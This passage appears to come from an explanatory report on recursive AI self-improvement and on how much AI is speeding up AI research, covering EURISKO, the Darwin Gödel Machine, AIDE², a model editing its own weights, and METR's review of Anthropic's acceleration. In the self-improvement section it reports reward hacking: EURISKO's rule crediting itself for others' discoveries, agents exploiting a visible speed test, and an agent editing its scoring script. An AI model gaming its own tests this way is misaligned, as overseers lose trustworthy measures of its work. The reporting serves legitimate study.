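Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also trail by months. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was about two months behind the trend line in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about six months behind that November. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model of October 2026 was six to seven months behind the closed ones. The same delay means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Six months of progress was about 3 ECI points at the old rate and is 7 at the new one. If AI progress became much faster, a developer three months behind could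 miss most of a hard takeoff.

All these comparisons date a model from its public release, but companies use their models internally first. If two companies release models with the same score on the same day, one after a month of internal use and the other after four, the second company was three months ahead. A company that was pulling away could also withhold its best model, either for safety or to help with its own research.

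Outsiders sometimes see what such models can do. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that in early November 2026 a research system from PSI used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008, and had the proof by the third day. One proof can't place a model on the ECI or show whether OpenAI or Google had an equally good one. METR could estimate the pace of Anthropic's internal research only because the company let METR's investigators in.

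## Has any AI system improved itself by rewriting its own code?

Some AI systems have done this in a limited sense. Since 2025, several AI agents have rewritten parts of their own code and scored much higher on tests as a result. In November 2026, researchers also reported that a language model had improved itself by editing its own parameters. But people chose the tests, and each system left important parts of itself unchanged. Nobody has yet shown a system that keeps getting better at improving itself, which is what the seed AI theory required.

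In most of these systems, a program proposes a change to some code, runs the new version and scores it on a test. If the score is good enough, it keeps the change, and the next round builds on the changes it has kept. The systems differ mainly in which code they can change and in who or what judges the result.

### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, solved problems with rules of thumb. It could also write new rules, change old ones and score their usefulness, and it applied this process to itself. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of self-improving AI, EURISKO competed in a national championship for a space-battle game by designing fleets, simulating battles and adjusting its strategy after defeats. It won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organizers changed the game's rules.

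But one of EURISKO's rules got a high usefulness score without discovering anything important. When other rules made discoveries, it added its own name to the list of discoverers, and its score rose almost to the maximum. It could do this because the rules could alter the records that EURISKO used to judge them. Lenat later turned to Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that Hanson admired.

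Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a way to rule out bad changes. His theoretical program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its code, its goal and what its designers know about its environment. It then searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now is better than continuing to search, even allowing for the better programs that further search might find. If the formal description is right, any switch the machine makes is therefore the best one available.

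The proof requirement makes this impractical. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful changes may have no proof, but the bigger problem is how long the search for a proof could take. Schmidhuber's initial method tries many small proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a much smaller share of the time. If these programs can use ten different instructions, and the one that finds the proof is 30 instructions long, the search could take around 10³⁰ times as many steps as running that program alone. The method is "optimal" only in the sense that this factor stays the same as the proofs get harder.

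Another difficulty with modern AI is that the effect of a change to an agent depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for testing code, which may suit one setup but confuse an agent in another. Nobody knows how to prove in advance whether the tool will help, but it's fairly easy to try it and see.

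### Agents that test their changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to improve code by trial and error. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first writes instructions for the task and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then picks earlier programs from a database, uses the models to modify them, and runs and scores the new versions. It adds the best correct ones to the database, keeping some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

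Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These savings are worth a lot of money to Google but small compared with the usual pace of AI progress. If better methods normally bring a threefold gain each year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress.

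AlphaEvolve helped train the family of models it runs on. But it didn't rewrite those models or its own search procedure, and people chose each problem it worked on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to rewriting itself. It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests, and it changes an agent's harness, the code that gives a language model its tools, instructions and workflow. The model itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, did not change. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

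In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its test attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the new agent on programming problems and kept it if it could still edit code. Mediocre agents could therefore stay in the archive, and some later had much better descendants.

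After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary. For example, it could view and replace part of a file instead of the whole file, and it made several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, reports a similar gain, from 17% to 53% on a random subset of the same benchmark.

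The most thorough attempt is Weco AI's AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to improve an agent that does machine-learning research. In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of the agent's harness and accepted seven. Each new version worked on a set of research and programming tasks within a fixed budget. The agent could see its scores on public data while it worked, but AIDE² accepted a rewrite only if it improved the results on hidden data.

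The agent's average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one divided its effort among five strategies and, every five steps, tried improving the best solution with a different strategy. The final agent also gave the model short summaries of earlier work instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. It matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks.

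The human-built agent proposed the rewrites, using a stronger model than the agents under test used, so the eight days of AI work built on the two years of human work rather than replacing it. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

### A model that edits its own parameters

None of these systems changed the language model's parameters, also called weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models change them directly. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and its graded answers to math problems, and let it run itself a limited number of times. They blocked normal training methods, so the model had to work out each change and write code to make it.

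The main experiment had eight sessions. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit on problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted edits in three. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

Much of the gain seems to have come from fixing the model's habit of not stopping. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. In an earlier session with a tight limit, about 80% of its answers were cut off, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers were then cut off. The edit probably helped the model use mathematical ability it already had, rather than giving it much new ability.

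Fan and colleagues also overwrote part of a copy of the model with random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty part and raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, against 58.5% for the original. But it also changed 19 undamaged parts. Its change to the faulty part alone would have restored accuracy to 55%. The model could locate the damage but could not yet identify which of its changes helped.

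Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. This suggests that more capable models might be better at editing themselves, but the evidence comes from only a few sessions with one model family.

### Why the gains level off

A better harness can stop a model from wasting attempts, but it can't supply all the knowledge and reasoning the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed model limits what their system can achieve. Even when a program improves something important, it may be able to change only a small part of it. AlphaEvolve made some of the code used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That code must therefore have taken only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup could save more than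 that.

Using a fixed test also limits self-improvement. As agents get better at the test, fewer useful changes are left to find, and more of the apparent gains come from luck or from features that suit only that test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's second experiment, on the Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 problems used during the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, which was still more than twice the original agent's 14.2%. The final version of AIDE² scored higher than the version accepted at step 47 on the test used for selection, but did worse on two of the four outside benchmarks.

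Checking changes also takes a lot of time and computing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks, even though most agents attempted only a small part of the benchmark. *The RSI Tax* (2026) found that when deployed agents improve themselves as they work, repeatedly checking the improvements can use more computing than the tasks themselves, and that the agents never use many of the things they produce along the way. Smaller tests would allow more rounds, but they would also let through more changes that scored well by luck, and one bad change can affect every later round that builds on it.

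Finally, a system may learn to exploit its test, as EURISKO's rule did. Researchers call this reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues checked for it by asking agents to speed up small programs for AI chips. They measured the speed-up in an isolated test that the agents could see, then put the programs into real training runs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent exploited the visible test in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%.

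Self-improvement therefore doesn't have to make reward hacking worse, at least when the decisive scores stay hidden. But a rate of almost one in three is still high, and hiding the scores doesn't fully separate an agent from its test. The final version of AIDE²'s agent included a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had crashed whenever any test case failed. The patch was useful, but an agent that can edit its scoring script might also be able to corrupt it.

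### Do the improved systems make better improvements?

A system can improve itself many times without becoming any better at improving itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) requires a recursively self-improving system to get "better at getting better". *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a more precise criterion. A system achieves recursive gain if the next system it helps to build is a more efficient improver, meaning that it needs less work for an improvement of similar size or gets a bigger one from the same resources. Sunehag calls this recursive self-improvement only if it continues over a series of successors.

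Suppose an agent spends 100 hours raising its test score from 40% to 50%. This is recursive gain only if the agent has also become better at making improvements. To test for that, researchers could give the old and new versions the same program to improve and the same budget. The new version would pass if it needed only 60 hours to make an improvement that takes the old one 100.

| System | What proposed the changes | What it changed | Evidence of recursive gain |
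|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its own rules | Its own rules | No clear evidence |
| Gödel machine | A proof-searching program | Any part of itself | Possible in theory, but no practical version exists |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | Other software, including code for training Gemini | Slightly cheaper training, with no measured effect on later improvements |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents in its archive | The agents' own harnesses | Some, over 80 rounds |
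| AIDE² | A human-built agent | A research agent's harness | Inconclusive |
| Qwen3.5 27B | The original model | Its own parameters | None, since each session started from the original model |

The best evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent, rather than the newer ones, made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the newer agents were better at making changes. But the full system's gains didn't clearly speed up, so the newer agents' greater skill may only have offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

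Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² more directly in an "ignition test". They had the agent accepted at step 47 propose changes in three new runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent propose them in three others. All six runs started with the same agent to improve. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40. That would be an important gain if it held up, but three runs each are too few to tell.

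The original run finished at 0.778, almost the same as both averages. With the model and tasks fixed, the gains may have been running out near that level whichever agent proposed the changes. If so, this test couldn't have shown much difference between the two agents, and a harder set of tasks would be a better test for recursive gain.

Some newer systems try more deliberately to improve the process of self-improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) discusses two, *Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent*, that can also change the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to build on by measuring how productive a whole family of descendants is. This is sensible because the agent with the best score may not have the best successors. But a system that can change its self-modification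 procedure won't necessarily keep improving it.

### How this differs from training a new model

AI companies mostly improve their models by training new ones. A new training run can change the data, the network's design and almost every parameter, and can use far more computing power. Zhang and colleagues left model training out of their experiment because training a large model is expensive. They suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code.

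People also have a larger role in a company's development loop, partly because AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results, as Der Spiegel (2026) reports. Faster development at a company doesn't necessarily mean recursive gain, because, as Sunehag notes, AI can speed up development even if each new improvement takes more total work than the last.

Better harnesses and better models can also reinforce each other. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their original agent still solved only about a fifth of the SWE-bench problems, but the improved agent's score rose from 50% to 59.5%. So some of the gains from a better harness can carry over to a company's next model, and that model may benefit more from the harness.

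The two kinds of loop run at very different speeds. AIDE² tried a new version of its agent about every two hours, while a large training run can take months. Editing parameters directly might combine some advantages of both. It changes the model itself, and each of Fan and colleagues' most successful sessions took only a few hours on a single chip. But their best edit gained 6.6 points, largely by helping a model finish its answers. For a hard takeoff, an AI would have to make improvements as large as those from a new training run, in a small fraction of the time, and keep finding more.

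## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up research at the leading companies considerably. In late 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Nobody has produced a better estimate, but this one is very uncertain, covers only one company, and rests mostly on evidence the public can't see.

Other studies mostly measure something narrower. Suppose a researcher spends half of a five-day week writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The week's work now takes 2.75 days, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done with AI as without it, a ratio called uplift. The pace at which the company's models improve rises by less, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments and because part of the improvement comes from bigger training runs. Someone could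 truthfully describe this company's speed-up as tenfold, 1.8-fold or less, depending on whether they mean coding, the researcher's work or model improvement.

### Experiments with programmers

METR (2026) describes two experiments with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and for each one METR decided at random whether they could use AI. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster (Kwa, 2026).

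The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began the second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither result rules out zero effect, but the second experiment had a worse problem, which was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably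 made people pickier. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but considers the data only very weak evidence of its size.

In METR's May 2026 survey, engineers and researchers reported an average uplift of around 2, according to Kwa. That figure needs to be adjusted downward, because people in the 2025 trial who thought they were 20% faster were actually slower, overestimating their speed by a factor of about 1.4. With the same error, a reported uplift of 2 would mean an actual uplift of about 1.4. But nobody knows whether people still overestimate by that much. Part of the error came from inexperience with AI tools, which is no longer much of a problem among people who build them.

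### What the companies report about their own work

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its programming agent, Claude Code. This share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If people spent as long explaining, checking and fixing the code as they used to spend writing it, research wouldn't speed up at all.

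The amount of code is somewhat more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, after four years in which the number had stayed flat. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. AI-written code can pass its tests and still be poor. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that open-source maintainers would reject about half of the code changes from recent agents that had passed SWE-bench. However, many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was roughly as good as human code by mid-2026.

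In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This last condition is sensible because AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, which Anthropic probably would not have paid for.

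Anthropic expected the true productivity uplift from AI to be somewhat less than fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift strictly, as one where the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The writer considered an uplift that large very unlikely.

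The company's most dramatic figure comes from a test it repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. So AI is now far better than people at this kind of work, where the goal is fixed and every attempt gets a clear score. Real training runs are unlikely to see similar gains, because companies have already optimized their important code heavily. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's code saved only 1% of the training time.

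Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various models the work up to each of those points and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

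The test consists entirely of moments when Anthropic's researchers chose badly, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researchers chose well. The 13-point improvement in five months is more meaningful, because the selection was the same for both models.

Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a whole project on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Their method didn't transfer well to full-sized models, which seriously limits its practical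 use.

All these numbers come from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited them, and that the company published them days after filing to go public. The numbers also don't measure much of what makes research slow. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals, and that people decide which problems are worth working on and which results to trust.

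OpenAI's researchers are also handing over a lot of work to models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that token use by a researcher at the 90th percentile roughly doubled between July 10 and August 15, 2026, to $7,500 a day. At that rate, a researcher would use almost $2 million worth of inference compute in a working year. The real cost to OpenAI may be only a tenth of that, but dprkay still doubts the company could afford more than a few further doublings. The spending also doesn't show how much the models speed up research. A company wouldn't spend this much on something it thought was useless, but it might well do so for something that made research only 30% faster.

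### From lines of code to uplift

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. The simplest model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else:

uplift = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and they spent half their time coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with coding.

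The uplift depends very little on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if AI made coding about 23 times faster. That frees so much time that their uplift is still 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a speed-up of 4.2 is enough to explain the extra code, and the uplift is 3.07.

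The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's new code is similarly bloated, by a factor of 1.83, its real output has risen only 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also produce code they barely need, partly because doing so has become fun. On the other hand, if AI made the rest of their work only 1.3 times faster, the estimate without these discounts would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

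Kwa's central estimate of the labor uplift from AI is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The figure seems reasonable for spring 2026, and it is well below the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed depends on labor to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. The estimate therefore also fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

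### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, including the risk that the models automate research. METR has reviewed this part of the reports, with access to some private information.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and crudely worded answers, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published.

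By August, Anthropic's position had changed. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was also less confident of this than before, because its best tests had become too easy to show further improvement.

METR saw a private version of the August report, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

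That criticism is fair, because two was the number that mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's assessment

METR then carried out the most thorough investigation so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders normally can't include in their estimates.

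METR's access was limited. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

Most of the published evidence is about AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay gives the new rate on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

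The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate because it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for different assumptions about how task difficulty varies. With other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone.

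METR thought that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though this percentage is a subjective guess. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

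METR mainly found people doing research faster with AI's help, rather than AI doing research by itself. According to Bot Mutiny, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Some researchers, however, described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

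### Could something else explain the acceleration?

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies might tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Tuning is a problem for any estimate like this because it can raise scores without improving models equally at other work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its models.

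Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method its rivals already used. In a comment on METR's findings in the long-running LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that reasoning models roughly doubled OpenAI's rate of progress in 2024, while Anthropic's rate didn't change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. Few people credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents available in 2024 weren't very good. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

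This is a strong objection. It could also explain why the figure for all developers is lower, since METR's baseline period includes the months when OpenAI was already moving quickly. METR partly agrees, because it thinks non-AI factors mattered a lot in late 2025. But it thinks AI has since become the main reason progress is still so fast, and most of its evidence for this is secret. If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's best score should keep rising at about the same pace as it has since 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of that trend in November, but only by about as much as chance and revisions to the index could explain, so the public data don't yet show whether nostalgebraist is right.

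The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and little other change. The newer internal models make a jump alone less plausible. But dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a faster trend afterwards, which also fitted well. In that fit, progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before it, or 1.69 times if the faster trend began ten weeks later. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the acceleration look larger than it was.

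An acceleration well below a factor of two is quite possible, and so is a smaller role for AI, but it's much harder to explain the whole change without AI. Anthropic hired more people, but it had been growing before too, and METR checked the most obvious alternative, training compute. The improvement also came when researchers started delegating hours of work at a time to agents, which is when one would expect AI to start making a difference.

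### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in methods, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

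Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a list of the methods that saved the most compute would be very valuable to a competitor, but the public can't tell whether Anthropic removed only details like that. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Even the full evidence might not have settled the question, because METR said much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

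Anthropic also had a financial interest in the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was planning what could be the largest stock offering ever, and investors might pay more for a company whose models are improving twice as fast. But a finding that AI is rapidly speeding up its own development also makes regulation more likely, and in September Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. The company's public report in August had also made the acceleration sound smaller than its private report did, which doesn't look like an attempt to impress investors.

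METR isn't completely independent either. It took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's redactions. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. This is a good reason to think METR wasn't looking for a dramatic result. People who change their minds after seeing private evidence are more convincing than people who already believed the conclusion. They could still be wrong, so someone with access to the same data but no relationship with Anthropic should check their work.

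### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration counts as "dramatic" once progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason. In its S-1, the filing required before a company sells shares in the United States, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

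That depends on how one reads the policy. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace only about 1.8-fold. If the policy requires AI to account for the entire doubling, Anthropic would be just short. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest earlier period, while METR's baseline is an average that may include an unusually slow stretch. Cotra's reading is reasonable, since the policy requires only a plausible link to AI, but METR's evidence can't distinguish 1.8 from 2.

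### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than two. The argument treats progress as growth in effective compute. Let s be the share of that growth that normally comes from training compute, and suppose training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Compute then still contributes s, so for total progress to rise from 1 to 2, the contribution of better methods has to rise from 1 − s to 2 − s. Methods must therefore improve faster by a factor of:

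(2 − s)/(1 − s)

This comes to 2.5 if compute accounts for a third of normal progress, and 3 if it accounts for half. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the labor alone makes methods improve only 1.4 times as fast. To make them improve two to three times as fast without extra compute, researchers need a labor uplift of four to nine times (2² to 3²).

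The last step accounts for each improvement taking more work to find than the one before. A company that makes progress twice as fast reaches the harder improvements sooner. Hiring used to make up for this, but the number of people isn't growing any faster than it was, so AI's uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift at Anthropic must be about ten, as if every researcher could fit ten working days into one. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have had the same effect.

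Anthropic's employees gave a similar number in informal Slack polls in October, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. People voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. The polls add little to Cotra's argument, given how badly programmers judged their own speed in 2025. Being 12 times faster at one's own tasks is also a smaller gain than being ten times faster at everything, including talking to colleagues and thinking about results.

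Cotra's answer changes a lot if the starting estimate is wrong. The table applies the first two steps to METR's main results and to the low and high figures METR wouldn't have found surprising. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speed-up | Uplift needed if compute gives a third of progress | Uplift needed if compute gives half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
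| 1.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 25 |

An uplift of ten is therefore possible but far from established. Small errors grow at each step, and METR's range for the overall speed-up allows an uplift anywhere from about 2 to 25. The weight given to labor matters less. Using Greenblatt's 0.55 instead of 0.5 lowers the uplift needed to double progress from about 6–9 to about 5–7.

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for spring 2026 implies that methods were improving about 1.6 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March would raise it by 1.5 to 1.7. For the overall pace to have doubled by October, the uplift must have grown very quickly over the summer, or AI must have helped with much more than code. Both are possible, since Anthropic's internal models improved a great deal over the summer and code output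 had already more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. But the spring figures fit just as well with an overall speed-up of about 1.4, which is what METR found when it included every developer.

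## When would AI-driven research accelerate without further outside inputs?

AI research would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if the help from better AI outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the help from better AI was a bit more than half as strong as it would need to be. But their inputs are so uncertain that the true strength could be much lower, or already high enough.

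### Why progress fades when ideas get harder to find

Most of the mathematics starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it makes the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depend on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, so that twice as many people have less than twice as many ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same team can achieve.

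Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a team of fixed size doubles efficiency in its first year. The team never runs out of ideas, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the company would have to double the team every year.

The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. When growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. With a return of 0.5, effort has to grow twice as fast as efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate.

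### Adding AI to the model

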